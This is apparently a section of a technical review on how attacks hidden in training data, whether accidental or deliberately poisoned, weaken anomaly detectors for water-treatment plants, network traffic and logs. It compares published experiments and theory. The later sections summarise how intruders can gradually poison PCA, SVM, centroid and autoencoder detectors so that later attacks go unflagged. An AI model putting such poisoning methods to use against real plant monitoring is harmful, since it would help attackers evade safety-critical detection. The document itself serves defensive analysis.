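Using more neighbours is the obvious remedy. Gu, Akoglu and Rinaldo (2019), in *Statistical Analysis of Nearest Neighbor Methods for Anomaly Detection*, prove that with enough neighbours, every attack scores higher than the normal records in the dense interior of the data, provided the attacks lie far enough away. The guarantee requires k/n, the number of neighbours divided by the number of training records, to be larger than the contamination ratio ε. With 50,000 records and a contamination ratio of 1%, k has to exceed 500. Otherwise the attacks could all sit at a single point, where each would have a distance of zero to its k nearest neighbours. Even with enough neighbours, normal records near the edge of the data can still score as high as attacks, so rare but legitimate operating states would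 continue to cause false alarms.

Some versions of the method average the distances to all k nearest neighbours instead of using only the distance to the kth. If k is 10 and an attack has five near-copies in the training data, its average score is about half its distance to the normal data, while its tenth-neighbour score is about the full distance. With ten near-copies, both scores fall to almost zero, so averaging gives no extra protection when k is too small.

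The local outlier factor (LOF) treats a record as anomalous if its surroundings are sparser than those of its neighbours. With 20 neighbours, a group of a little more than 20 attack records can make a new attack look normal, because its neighbours are all attacks in equally dense surroundings. The attack records don't have to be near-copies, since LOF compares densities within the group and largely ignores the group's distance from other records. Gu and colleagues found that LOF classified some of the anomalies in a distant cluster as normal, while nearest-neighbour methods and isolation forest did not make this mistake.

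The fast version of angle-based detection that Ozbek and colleagues ran has a similar weakness, because it calculates angles from only ten neighbours. All three methods did well when trained on clean SWaT data and badly when the training set contained attacks. Ozbek and colleagues attribute this to the methods' dependence on local neighbourhoods, distances and angles. They didn't test that explanation, but it follows fairly directly from how the scores are calculated.

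### Detectors that summarise the whole dataset

Principal component analysis (PCA) is less sensitive to a few copies of an attack because every record contributes to the directions it keeps. Attacks can still tilt those directions, because PCA keeps the directions of greatest variance and a record's contribution to the variance grows with the square of its distance from the mean.

In the tank, with each column rescaled to run from 0 to 1, frozen records lie about 0.41 from the plane of normal operation. If they make up 1% of the data, they add less than 0.002 to the variance perpendicular to the plane, compared with 0.25 or more along each of the two directions within it, so PCA keeps those two directions and the attack still stands out. If the same share of attacks lay 13 times as far away, as could happen with unscaled traffic counts, their direction would have more variance than one of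 the two normal ones. PCA would then keep it and reconstruct the attacks with almost no error. Rousseeuw and Hubert report this kind of failure in light spectra from 180 archaeological glass vessels, where ordinary PCA didn't expose the outliers because they had tilted its directions towards themselves.

In a one-class SVM, a setting called ν limits the share of training records outside the boundary, and Ozbek and colleagues set it at 0.01. At a contamination ratio of 0.5%, all the attacks could stay outside the boundary. At 10%, at least nine in ten attacks must lie inside, however unusual they are. The detector's performance on SWaT still fell only slightly, perhaps partly because records inside the boundary receive graded scores, so a threshold set on clean data can separate attacks from normal records there. The method also limits the weight of any one training record to 1/(νn), where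 n is the number of training records. With 50,000 records, that limit is one five-hundredth of the total weight.

Isolation forest reduces the effect of small attacks by sampling the training data. Each of its 100 trees is built from 256 records, so five attack records in a pool of 276,700 would appear, on average, in fewer than one tree. The five copies that defeat a nearest-neighbour score would hardly change the forest's average. But when attacks make up 1% of the pool, a typical tree contains two or three attack records, and at 9% it contains 23.

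*Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives an exact formula for the expected number of random cuts needed to isolate a record when the data have one column. With one attack at 0 and 99 normal records at 10, 11, 12 and so on up to 108, the formula gives an average of 3.3 cuts for the attack and 5.3 for the outermost normal record, at 108. If there are instead five attacks, at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the normal records run from 14 to 108, the gap between the two groups is still 10. But the attacks now mask one another. Four of the five need between 5.4 and 6.0 cuts on average, more than the outermost normal record, so a forest would rank them as less suspicious than that record.

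Zheng and colleagues prove that the gap needed to expose every member of such a cluster grows with the square of the number of attacks in it. Their proof covers only a single column and trees grown on all the data, and they show that the formula does not hold in two dimensions. The formula may overstate the gap needed in SWaT, where the attacks are spread over many columns and isolation forest's score barely dropped, though its score on clean data was among the lowest.

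Sampling the training data is a deliberate defence against masking and swamping. *Malicious Overtones* (2019), which looks for data theft in network traffic, notes that growing trees on subsets of the data helps the forest cope with both. Without enough sampling, extra data can make detection worse. *Improved Anomaly Detection by Using the Attention-Based Isolation Forest* (2022) reports a synthetic dataset on which the forest's F1-score fell as the training set grew, and links the fall to the same two effects.

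A histogram detector gives rare values high scores, so attacks in the training data lower the scores of later attacks with similar values. Suppose a column runs from 0 to 1 in ten bins, and a value's score is −log2(h + 0.1), where h is the share of records in its bin divided by the bin's width. A value in an empty bin scores 3.3 and one in a bin with half the records scores −2.4, a difference of 5.7. If attacks put 1% of all records into the empty bin, the difference shrinks to 4.7, and at 10% it shrinks to 2.2. Even then, the attack scores well above the common values.

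The minimum covariance determinant leaves suspicious records out of the fit. Rousseeuw and Hubert recommend basing it on the most compact half of the records when heavy contamination is likely, and on about three quarters otherwise. With three quarters, it can tolerate up to about 25% contamination before its estimates can become arbitrarily bad.

### What an autoencoder learns first

Nkashama and colleagues point out that an autoencoder's anomaly score is its reconstruction error, which is also what training minimises. If the training set contains attacks, training therefore lowers the score that should later flag them.

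How far the reconstruction error on attacks falls depends partly on the network's capacity. A network with a narrow middle layer can store only a few patterns, so learning to rebuild the attacks would make it worse at rebuilding normal records, while a large network can learn to rebuild both.

Longer training also makes the model more likely to learn the attacks, because they account for a growing share of the error as it gets better at rebuilding normal records. Suppose normal and attack records both start with an average error of 25, and attacks make up 1% of the data. Attacks then account for 1% of the total error, and nearly all of the adjustment goes towards rebuilding normal records. Once the normal error has fallen to 1, while the attack error is still 25, attacks account for 20% of the total. When the normal error reaches 0.25, they account for half.

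*Leveraging Learning Bias for Noisy Anomaly Detection* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why networks learn normal patterns first. Normal records far outnumber anomalies, and they resemble one another, while anomalies vary more. The paper's evidence comes from photographs of factory products, where a scratch, a dent and a missing part have little in common. Only the first reason fully applies to a plant attack that leaves 1,200 nearly identical records, because those records are as consistent as normal operation and therefore easy to learn. Some cleaning methods look for attacks early in training, while the network has learned mostly normal patterns, and repeated attacks are probably the hardest for them to find.

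In networks that read sequences, a single attack record can also affect many windows of training data. The sequence autoencoder in the SWaT comparison takes overlapping windows of 30 time steps, so one stray attack record can appear in 30 of them. A continuous attack of 1,200 records affects only 1,229 windows, but 100 attack records scattered far apart would affect 3,000.

### What remains possible with contaminated data

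Contamination doesn't necessarily destroy the information needed to detect attacks. Let r(x) = p1(x)/p0(x), which measures how much more common a record is among attacks than in normal operation. A classic result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that ranking records by r is the best possible strategy: for any permitted false-positive rate, flagging the records with the highest r catches the most attacks. If p_ε takes the place of p0, the ratio becomes

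p1 / p_ε = r / ((1 − ε) + εr)

This value still rises with r for any ε below 1, so the ideal order of the records is unchanged, but the gaps between them shrink. At a contamination ratio of 10%, records with r of 1, 10 and 1,000 get values of 1, 5.3 and 9.9, and no value can exceed 10.

The catch is that calculating this ratio requires p1, and an operator with an unlabelled archive doesn't have it. Scoring records by how rare they are under p_ε is not an adequate substitute, as the cluster of attacks at 10 showed. What would help is a second sample with a different share of attacks. If one archive has a contamination ratio of a and another has a higher ratio b, then

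p_b / p_a = ((1 − b) + br) / ((1 − a) + ar)

and this also rises with r. A program that learns to tell records in the second archive from records in the first is therefore learning to rank them by r, although nobody has labelled a single attack.

*Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) covers the case where the first sample is clean. It proves that, at a fixed false-positive rate, the best classifier for separating the clean sample from the contaminated one is also the best for separating normal records from attacks. The method can also find attacks hidden among common values. One such record looks normal, but hundreds of them make those values more common than they are in the clean sample. Given enough records, the method could catch the patient intruder who understates the tank's rise by 4 mm.

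The theory requires normal operation to be the same in both samples. Otherwise, the classifier will treat a new pump or a change of season as an attack. The attacks also must not be too rare. In the bound derived by Blanchard and colleagues, the shortfall in catching attacks can be 1/ε times the shortfall in telling the samples apart, or 100 times at a ratio of 1%. If the two samples contain attacks at the same rate, they have the same distribution and comparing them reveals nothing. In Blanchard and colleagues' experiments, the AUC was close to 0.5, the value for random guessing, when the second sample held no attacks.

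Even a perfectly clean reference sample isn't enough to determine how many attacks last month's archive contains. Suppose that in clean data the tank is filling in half of the records and draining in the other half. In the archive, 49.5% of the records are filling, 49.5% are draining and 1% are frozen. It could be that 1% of the records are attacks and all of them are frozen, or that 3% are attacks, of which a third are frozen and the rest look exactly like normal operation. Both explanations fit the data perfectly, and collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help determine which is right.

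Blanchard and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that the attack distribution is not a mixture containing some of the normal distribution, a condition that later authors call irreducibility. The attack share is then the smallest that explains the difference between the samples, 1% in this example. Attacks and normal records may still overlap. *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection* (2013) gives the example of two bell curves with different means, which satisfy the condition as long as the normal curve is at least as wide as the attack curve.

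The condition can easily fail when analysts label attacks by time. If an intruder does nothing for half of a labelled attack and the plant runs as usual, some of the "attack" records show normal operation. An estimate that relies on the condition will then be too low.

Even if the condition holds, an operator with a finite sample can only sometimes show that an archive contains attacks, using the lower confidence limit that Blanchard and colleagues construct for the attack share. They also prove that for continuous data no useful upper limit works for every possible attack distribution, because attacks can be arbitrarily hard to tell from normal records. An operator therefore can't use such a comparison to certify that an archive is clean without assuming something about what the attacks look like.

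*Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility* (Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues, 2023) shows that we can calculate the share of attacks if we know, for some region of the data, the highest probability that a record there is normal. Suppose an investigation finds that about 2% of last month's ordinary-looking filling records came from attacks, so 98% were normal. Filling records are also 0.99 times as common as in the clean data. Multiplying 0.98 by 0.99 gives a normal share of 97%, and so an attack share of 3%. The calculation is simple, but someone must first find out which of the ordinary-looking records came from attacks.

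## How much does detection fall in controlled experiments?

Researchers measure the effect of contamination using data whose labels they trust. They add known attack records to the training set, retrain the detector and test it on data they have not altered. Contamination of 1% ruins the detector in some of these experiments, while 25% has little effect in others.

### Eleven detectors on a water-treatment plant

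The most detailed results for industrial data come from the SWaT comparison by Ozbek and colleagues, who altered the training data in three ways. In random injection, they added attack records chosen at random. In similarity-targeted injection, they added the attack records closest to the average normal record. In feature noise, they slightly changed the values in some normal records, as a faulty database might, and added no attacks.

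The experiments tested each contamination method by injecting records equal to 1%, 3%, 5% and 10% of the clean training set. Because injected records enlarge the set, adding 10% gives a contamination ratio of 9.09%. Eleven detectors and three random seeds produced 396 contaminated training runs and 33 clean ones. After each run, a new threshold was chosen on the same untouched, labelled validation data.

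The table gives averages over the three seeds. The last two columns describe the worst of the twelve combinations of method and budget.

| Detector | F1-score, clean training | False-negative rate, clean training | Largest loss of F1 | Lowest F1-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.813 | 0.31 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histogram (HBOS) | 0.771 | 0.34 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
| One-class SVM | 0.814 | 0.29 | 0.068 | 0.746 |
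| Isolation forest | 0.733 | 0.42 | 0.000 | 0.733 |
| Minimum covariance determinant | 0.726 | 0.32 | 0.126 | 0.600 |
| Cluster-based LOF | 0.754 | 0.39 | 0.182 | 0.572 |
| Autoencoder, single records | 0.867 | 0.20 | 0.302 | 0.565 |
| Autoencoder, sequences (LSTM-AE) | 0.881 | 0.20 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| Local outlier factor (LOF) | 0.876 | 0.14 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Nearest neighbour (KNN) | 0.848 | 0.23 | 0.648 | 0.200 |
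| Angle-based (ABOD) | 0.874 | 0.20 | 0.674 | 0.200 |

The three detectors with the lowest scores were among the five best when trained on clean data. At their worst, they were no more useful than raising an alarm on every record, which would give an F1-score of 0.217 on this test set. Most of the drop came with small amounts of injection. With 1% random injection, LOF had already fallen to 0.40, KNN to 0.34 and ABOD to 0.31. The sequence autoencoder, which scored best when trained on clean data, fell to 0.44 at 1%, while the single-record autoencoder declined gradually and reached its lowest score at 10%.

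Isolation forest never scored below its clean baseline, but even with clean training it missed 42% of attack records, compared with 14% for LOF. PCA is a better choice on these numbers because it had the highest score under the worst contamination and trained in 1.5 seconds, while KNN took more than four minutes.

Similarity-targeted injection, which picks the attacks that look most normal, did less harm than random injection at low budgets but severely harmed LOF, KNN and ABOD at 10%. The size of the attack pool probably explains much of this. Ozbek and colleagues had about 38,200 attack records for training. A 1% budget uses only 7% of them, but a 10% budget uses about 27,700, or 72%, so the selection must include many attacks that look less normal.

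Feature noise made little difference to any detector, but the noise was very mild. It typically moved a value by 0.15 of its column's standard deviation, in at most a tenth of the records. The experiment didn't include errors like a sensor reading consistently too low for a month, which could have a much larger effect.

### How much of the loss comes from the test design?

Ozbek and colleagues randomly assigned individual records to the training, validation and test sets for every detector except the sequence autoencoder. SWaT has one record a second, so neighbouring seconds of the same attack could be split between the training and test data. At a 10% budget, the training pool contained about half of the attack records in the dataset. For roughly three quarters of the attack records in the test set, the pool therefore contained the record from one second before or after.

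The random split is a reasonable test of whether a detector can catch an attack it has already trained on, but a poor guide to how it would handle a new one. It especially penalises nearest-neighbour methods, because records a second apart are often almost identical, so attack records in the test set can have near-copies in the training set. Normal test records have near-copies there too, which inflates these methods' results on clean data. Both effects widen the measured drop. Ozbek and colleagues list the split among their study's limitations.

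PCA, the one-class SVM, the histogram detector and isolation forest kept nearly all of their performance even though the training data contained near-copies of the test attacks, a flaw that makes this result more convincing.

A second problem is that one attack dominates the dataset. *An Evaluation of Anomaly Detection and Diagnosis in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) reports that it lasted 598 minutes, while every other attack took less than 30. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) describes it as a ten-hour disruption of the plant's filtration. At one record a second, it accounts for about 35,900 of the 54,621 attack records, or two thirds. About two thirds of randomly injected records therefore come from this attack, as do about two thirds of the attack records in the test set.

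A detector that missed this attack but caught every other attack record, with no false alarms, would have an F1-score of only 0.51, so missing this one attack could explain much of the collapse in the KNN and LOF scores. Catching only this attack would give a false-negative rate of 0.34, the same as the histogram detector's and close to PCA's. Results for each attack would show whether the stable detectors were catching much else.

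The long attack also helps explain why 1% was enough to defeat KNN, which trained on a sample of 50,000 records. Five near-copies of an attack in the training sample are just enough to hide it from KNN. If the researchers drew that sample after adding the attacks, it would have contained about 495 attack records, about 325 of them from the ten-hour attack. An attack lasting ten minutes would have contributed about five.

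The 2021 evaluation cut the long attack to 550 seconds because it skewed every detector's score. Making the same cut here, and keeping each attack entirely in either the training or the test data, would give a fairer estimate of how much training on attacks reduces detection.

It's also doubtful that the baseline was completely clean. Ozbek and colleagues write that they pooled SWaT's normal-operation file with its attack-period file. But their counts, 395,298 normal records and 54,621 attack records, are exactly those that *DKD-KAN* (2026) gives for the attack-period file alone. *SRLR* (2025) lists another 495,000 records from normal operation, and the total is too small to include them. Most of the detectors therefore seem to have learned normal operation from data recorded between attacks, when the plant was sometimes still recovering. The 2021 evaluation points out that readings in SWaT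 can stay abnormal after an attack has ended.

The sequence autoencoder's result is the hardest to interpret because its test set may include attack records that were also injected into its training data. It trained on the normal-operation file and was tested on the second half of the attack-period file. The injected records came from a random 70% of the attack records in the whole pool. Unless the researchers excluded the second half of the attack-period file from that pool, about 70% of the attack records in the test set were candidates for injection. For the other ten detectors, the researchers state that the injected and test records don't overlap, but they don't state this for the autoencoder.

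They also appended the attack records to the normal series one at a time, then cut the result into windows of 30 steps. If the records were in random order, each of these windows would have mixed moments from different attacks in a sequence that no real attack produces. Learning to rebuild such sequences might make the network better at rebuilding almost anything. The fall from 0.88 to 0.44 is real, but it may have little to do with the effect of an overlooked attack in a plant's history.

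Ozbek and colleagues gave both autoencoders an advantage by choosing their final settings partly on how well each network performed under 10% similarity-targeted injection. Most of the other detectors kept default or near-default settings. An operator without labelled attacks couldn't tune a network this way.

### Network traffic and system logs

Nkashama and colleagues earlier ran a similar experiment on network traffic, using only neural networks. They set aside part of the attack data for contamination, used the same test set at every contamination level, and repeated each experiment 20 times. Their percentages are true contamination ratios, so their 12% corresponds to a budget of 13.6%. They used a labelled fifth of the test set to find the threshold with the best F1-score. The losses therefore come more from distorted scores than from badly placed thresholds, as in the SWaT comparison.

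Each cell gives the average F1-score with clean training, then at a contamination ratio of 12%:

| Detector | KDDCUP | NSL-KDD | CSE-CIC-IDS2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAGMM (autoencoder and a mixture of bell curves) | 0.94 → 0.41 | 0.86 → 0.78 | 0.42 → 0.16 |
| Plain autoencoder | 0.94 → 0.70 | 0.94 → 0.81 | 0.60 → 0.23 |
| NeuTraL AD (learned transformations) | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.94 → 0.82 | 0.62 → 0.25 |
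| ALAD (generative adversarial network) | 0.95 → 0.83 | 0.89 → 0.84 | 0.50 → 0.35 |
| DSEBM (energy-based network) | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.33 → 0.32 |
| DUAD (autoencoder that reselects its training data) | 0.97 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.79 | 0.57 → 0.43 |
| DAE-LR (autoencoder with a penalty on its middle layer) | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.63 → 0.42 |
| DUAD-LR (DUAD with the same penalty) | 0.98 → 0.91 | 0.92 → 0.92 | 0.68 → 0.44 |

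On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, the most modern of the three datasets, contamination sharply lowered the scores of every detector except DSEBM, whose score was already low. The plain autoencoder had already fallen from 0.60 to 0.42 at a contamination ratio of 5%. DAGMM ended at 0.16, which is worse than flagging every record as an attack. Given the dataset's share of attacks, that would score at least 0.20. Nkashama and colleagues also tested the detectors on the corrected version of the dataset published by Liu, Engelen and others. The detectors scored higher there with clean training data but still declined steeply with contamination, so labelling errors in the original don't explain the decline.

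The most dramatic drop in the table, DAGMM's fall from 0.94 to 0.41, came from contaminating the training data with ordinary connections rather than attacks. Four fifths of the records in KDDCUP are attacks, which is awkward for anomaly detection. *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2022), an earlier version of the same work, explains that the labels were swapped to make the majority count as normal. The later paper gives the same "attack" share of 19.69%, so the detectors were therefore learning attack traffic as normal. The result still shows how a minority class can distort a model, but an operator should give the number little weight.

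Contamination can also produce false alarms. *ContraLog* (2026) tests a detector on logs from a distributed file system called HDFS, using equal numbers of normal and abnormal test sequences. The results allow a calculation of the false-positive rate:

| Stated contamination | Precision | Recall | F1-score | Implied false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 5% |
| 3% | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 12% |
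| 5% | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 | 33% |

Recall fell by 15 percentage points, but an operator would notice the rise in false alarms far more, because one normal sequence in three raised an alarm. This is swamping, which also occurred in the water tank.

*ContraLog* describes flipping the labels of a fraction of the abnormal sequences, so its stated percentages may not be shares of the training set. Making up 5% of a set with 333,877 normal sequences would have taken about 17,600 abnormal ones, but the test period, half as long as the training period, contained only 3,235. The true contamination ratio may have been well under 1%, in which case the detector is more fragile than the table suggests.

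Other studies measure contamination differently. Koh, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AdaTrendLike*, moved 10% to 50% of the test set's anomalies into the training set. On SWaT that would be a contamination ratio of roughly 1% to 5%, counted in single records. *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* (2026) counts windows. In one benchmark, TODS, about 74% of the training windows contain an anomaly, though the share of individual readings that are anomalous can be fairly low. The same paper finds anomalies in the training portions of 122 of the 259 series in another benchmark, YAHOO, so a baseline labelled "0%" on data like these already contains anomalies.

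### Attacks that stand out and attacks that blend in

Much of the variation depends on how different the attacks are from normal activity. When Nkashama and colleagues plotted samples of their data in two dimensions, attacks and normal traffic were mostly separate in KDDCUP, but infiltration attacks overlapped heavily with normal traffic in CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The researchers give this overlap as the reason even DUAD couldn't discard those attacks from its training data. Such plots can distort distances, but the low scores after training on clean data also suggest that the attacks are hard to distinguish.

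The best example of attacks that stand out comes from software installation. In *SIGL*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2020) built a detector that records the processes, files and network connections an installer uses and links them in a graph. A separate autoencoder for each program learns to rebuild the graphs of genuine installations. Installers carrying malware start extra processes and contact unfamiliar addresses, so their graphs are hard to rebuild.

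Han and colleagues added malware from the test set to the training data, in amounts from 5% to 25% of the original training set. They left the same malware in the test set, so the detector had to flag malware it had been trained to treat as normal. The AUC stayed above 0.90 for most programs, even at 25%.

Before contamination, malicious installers scored far higher than genuine ones. For the text editor Notepad++, the lowest malicious score was about a hundred times the highest genuine score. Training on malware can greatly reduce such a gap and still leave malicious installers with the higher scores. Firefox's installer, which sometimes also ran updates, was harder to learn even from clean data (F1-score 0.74), and contamination affected it more.

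This is good evidence that a detector can still work when its training data is contaminated, but the AUC can stay high even when the threshold is badly placed. Han and colleagues normally set the threshold from the scores of genuine installations kept for validation. An operator whose validation data also contained malware might therefore see much worse results than the AUC implies.

Koh and colleagues found similar differences between datasets using a single detector, which learns the slow trends in sensor and server data and raises an alarm when the trend becomes unlikely. Contamination had little effect on MSL and SMAP, two sets of spacecraft telemetry where anomalies tend to be sudden spikes. It did more harm on SWaT, where some attacks change the readings gradually and the detector came to treat those changes as normal variation. On PSM, a set of server measurements, the detector widened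 its estimate of normal variation until it included the anomalies.

The researchers attribute the stable results on MSL and SMAP partly to their focus on smooth trends, which leaves spikes exposed. That may be so, but the detector's best F1-scores with ordinary training were only 0.31 and 0.38 on those datasets, compared with 0.85 on SWaT and 0.69 on PSM. On SMD, another server dataset that contamination barely affected, the score was 0.20. A detector that finds few anomalies to start with can't lose many, so a small loss is reassuring only when the clean score is good. The low starting score probably also explains DSEBM's steady 0.33 on network traffic.

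Some detectors still work at fairly high contamination ratios. On IOPS, a set of 17 server-metric series, *Supervision Recovery for Time Series Anomaly Detection via Context-Anchored Pairing* reports that detection remained useful when 20% to 30% of the reference windows were anomalous, although the losses became more apparent at that level.

### Attacks that repeat or return

Attacks do more damage when the training data contain many similar copies of them. In contrast to the SWaT comparison, *COMET* (2026) found that contaminated training data had a limited effect. Its detector scores new data partly by distance to stored training patterns, which ought to make it vulnerable. The experiment added synthetic anomalies to 5%, 10% and 25% of the time steps in the training data. Each anomaly lasted either one step or 20 and changed a fifth of the variables, typically by pushing them three standard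 deviations from the mean.

*COMET* attributes this tolerance to the variety of the injected anomalies and the averaging of distances over several neighbours. Both explanations are plausible. Ten hours of one attack can supply the five close copies that would make a nearest-neighbour score miss it, but scattered, dissimilar anomalies don't. However, the test sets contained the benchmarks' own anomalies, which needn't resemble the synthetic ones. The experiment therefore shows that the detector tolerates some unrelated anomalies in its training data, but not whether it would miss an attack it had trained on.

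The two oldest network datasets give mixed evidence on whether duplicate records make contamination worse. NSL-KDD is a version of KDDCUP without the duplicates. DAGMM lost 0.53 on KDDCUP and only 0.08 on NSL-KDD, which is consistent with duplicates making contamination worse, but DSEBM lost 0.04 on KDDCUP and 0.15 on NSL-KDD. The datasets also differ in their share of attacks, and the swapped labels complicate the comparison. A better experiment would add the same number of attack records each time, first from one long attack and then from many short ones.

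The evidence is clearer that contamination hides attacks like those in the training data. *IMPACT* (2026) reports that the AUC of existing methods fell steadily as its researchers moved more test anomalies into the training set, from 2% to 10%. The paper attributes this to the detectors beginning to accept test anomalies that resembled the contaminating ones.

*Robustness Evaluation of Deep Unsupervised Learning Algorithms for Intrusion Detection Systems* reports how well an autoencoder performed when a single type of attack made up 1% of its training data from CSE-CIC-IDS2018. The overall F1-score fell from 0.63 with clean training data to 0.57 with distributed denial-of-service attacks in the training set, 0.53 with botnet traffic and 0.50 with ordinary denial-of-service attacks.

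The autoencoder missed every botnet attack in the test when its training data included the botnet traffic. KitNET's botnet detection fell almost as far on UGR'16, but in the autoencoder experiment the researchers added only the botnet records.

Contamination with a mixture of attacks had a less predictable effect. When all attack types together made up 5% of the training set, the autoencoder raised more false alarms on normal traffic, but it also caught more of the infiltration and SQL injection attacks, which it had mostly missed before. The researchers chose a new threshold for each model, so some attacks could score above the threshold even as the scores became less reliable overall. The combined F1-score fell by 0.10 in the botnet experiment, but that figure alone does not show that one kind of attack had become undetectable.

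## What changes when someone contaminates the data on purpose?

Accidental contamination consists of whatever attacks happen to be in the logs. Someone who poisons a detector can choose the records, time them, and keep adding more until the detector fails. Experiments that inject random attacks measure an average loss, and the worst-case loss may be far larger. Even Ozbek and colleagues, who ran similarity-targeted injection on SWaT, followed a fixed rule and didn't search for the most damaging records.

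Regular retraining gives an intruder repeated chances to contaminate the training data. Operators retrain because models gradually go out of date as equipment ages and demand changes. If the water tank's detector retrains on readings from the patient intruder, who understates the rise by 4 mm a minute, it will predict a smaller rise. A false reading that would previously have set off the alarm may then pass.

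In *Defending OC-SVM based IDS from poisoning attacks* (2022), Zhang, Cushing and Grosso show how much the choice of records can matter. They trained a one-class SVM on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and then added attack records to the training set. When they added the records furthest from the SVM's boundary, accuracy fell to 0.5, which is no better than guessing on their balanced test set. This took fewer than one attack record for every ten normal ones. Adding the records nearest the boundary did no harm until their number passed a threshold that varied with the attack. On SWaT, the worst injection had lowered the same kind of detector's F1-score by only 0.07.

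Part of that contrast comes from the test design. In the SWaT comparison, resetting the threshold on clean data could correct for a shift in the detector's boundary. Zhang and colleagues probably also tested on some of the records they had injected. For one attack they had 91 records, and the test set needed about 83. That left about 8 for poisoning, but even the lowest poisoning level required about 37.

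The most damaging records were also easy to find. Before training, Zhang and colleagues removed outliers using DBSCAN, a clustering method that flags isolated records. In one experiment this brought accuracy back to 0.84, compared with 0.85 before poisoning. With a less suitable measure of distance, it reached only about 0.76. An attacker who expects such a filter has to use less conspicuous records, which did less harm in these experiments.

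### How far can an attacker push a detector?

Some of the earliest work on this problem was on detectors that use PCA to monitor traffic volumes across a whole network. Anyone who can add variance to the data can influence which directions PCA keeps. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) studied attackers who send extra traffic during training so that the detector will miss a later denial-of-service attack. *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, from the same year, reports that an attacker who spreads the poisoning over several rounds of retraining needs less extra traffic, but the poisoning takes moderately longer.

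Keeping more directions gave no useful protection. ANTIDOTE, the group's replacement, chooses its directions with a robust measure of spread instead of variance. It resisted the poisoning and raised far fewer false alarms than ordinary PCA did on the same poisoned data. These results cover only the poisoning attacks the group tried, and a different attack might do better.

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) argue that experiments alone can't establish security, because security concerns what could happen, not just what happens on average. They chose a detector simple enough to analyse mathematically. It stores the centroid (the average) of its training records and raises an alarm when a new record is more than a distance r from it. They assume the attacker knows the detector's exact state and can add records but not change existing ones.

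The number of records an attacker needs to inject depends on how many old records the detector keeps. Suppose the detector starts with n records and the attacker supplies all the new ones. If the detector keeps every record it accepts, each new one counts for less than the one before, and moving the centroid by D times r takes about n(e^D − 1) records. If it keeps only n records at a time, the attacker needs only about nD. With n at 10,000 and D at 5, the attacker needs roughly 1.5 million records if the detector keeps everything and 50,000 if its memory is fixed. Keeping every record makes the detector harder to poison but slower to adapt to legitimate changes.

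The attacker's position is much worse if other people supply most of the data. Let ν be the attacker's share of new records, and let D again be the centroid's displacement in units of r. A poisoned record can move the centroid by at most r/n, since a record further away than r would raise an alarm. An honest record pulls it back, on average, by Dr/n. The expected change in D with each new record is therefore at most

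(ν − (1 − ν)D) / n

which reaches zero when D = ν/(1 − ν). On average, the attacker can't push the centroid past that point, however long the campaign lasts. With 5% of the data, the limit is about 0.05 times r. To hide an attack that lies 1.5r from the original centroid, the attacker has to move the centroid by 0.5r, which takes a third of all new data.

This bound assumes that normal behaviour stays the same, that the attacker's share never exceeds ν, and that the detector accepts every honest record. The last assumption becomes doubtful as the centroid moves, because some honest records will then fall outside the permitted distance. In a further analysis, Kloft and Laskov replace it with a limit on the false alarms an attack may cause. Their experiments with real web traffic and exploits agreed closely with the theory.

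The bound is much less reassuring in an industrial plant than on a busy web server, where traffic from thousands of honest users keeps pulling the centroid back. An intruder who controls a water-level sensor supplies all of its new readings, so protection has to come from other sensors whose readings no longer fit the false ones.

### Why did the results for industrial detectors change?

Three studies by Moshe Kravchik and colleagues tested gradual poisoning on autoencoders that monitor industrial processes. The attacker controls one sensor, knows exactly how the detector works, and sends the same false readings to the detector and to the controller that runs the plant. The detector retrains only on data that raised no alarm, so the poison has to go undetected. It also must not cause false alarms on normal data, because those might alert the operator.

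The first results were encouraging for operators. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) couldn't hide any of ten SWaT attacks at full size. They hid four after shrinking them to between 34% and 70% of their recorded size, but one of these needed no poisoning because its error was already below the threshold. Adding two related sensors or actuators to the model stopped the three that relied on poisoning, and lowering the threshold stopped the other one.

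A year later, Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, reported that most of their attempts on SWaT succeeded. The two experiments differed in several ways:

| | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Ten, with the false readings recorded in SWaT | Seven of the ten, re-created by altering normal data |
| Size of the false readings | Mostly far outside the normal range, in two cases by more than 20 times its width | Shifts of 0.83 to 1.0 times the width of the normal range |
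| Sensors and actuators in each model | Two, or four in some repeat tests | Three or four |
| Result | No attack hidden at full size | Poisoning succeeded in 45 of 56 settings |

The results probably reversed because the attacks were different. SWaT's records contain the false readings but not the true ones they replaced, so in 2021 the researchers applied similar changes to normal data. They also left out the two most extreme attacks. In both studies' tests on artificial signals, poisoning could hide larger attacks when the false values stayed within the normal range. The number of sensors doesn't explain the reversal, because for two of the attacks the 2021 models used the same four sensors and actuators that had prevented poisoning in 2020. The researchers also rescaled the data, which left the network room to produce values outside the normal range. No experiment tested these changes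 separately, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

*Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (Kravchik, Demetrio and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to two other water datasets, BATADAL and WADI. Poisoning succeeded in seven of eight settings on each dataset, although each test covered only three or four signals from a much larger system.

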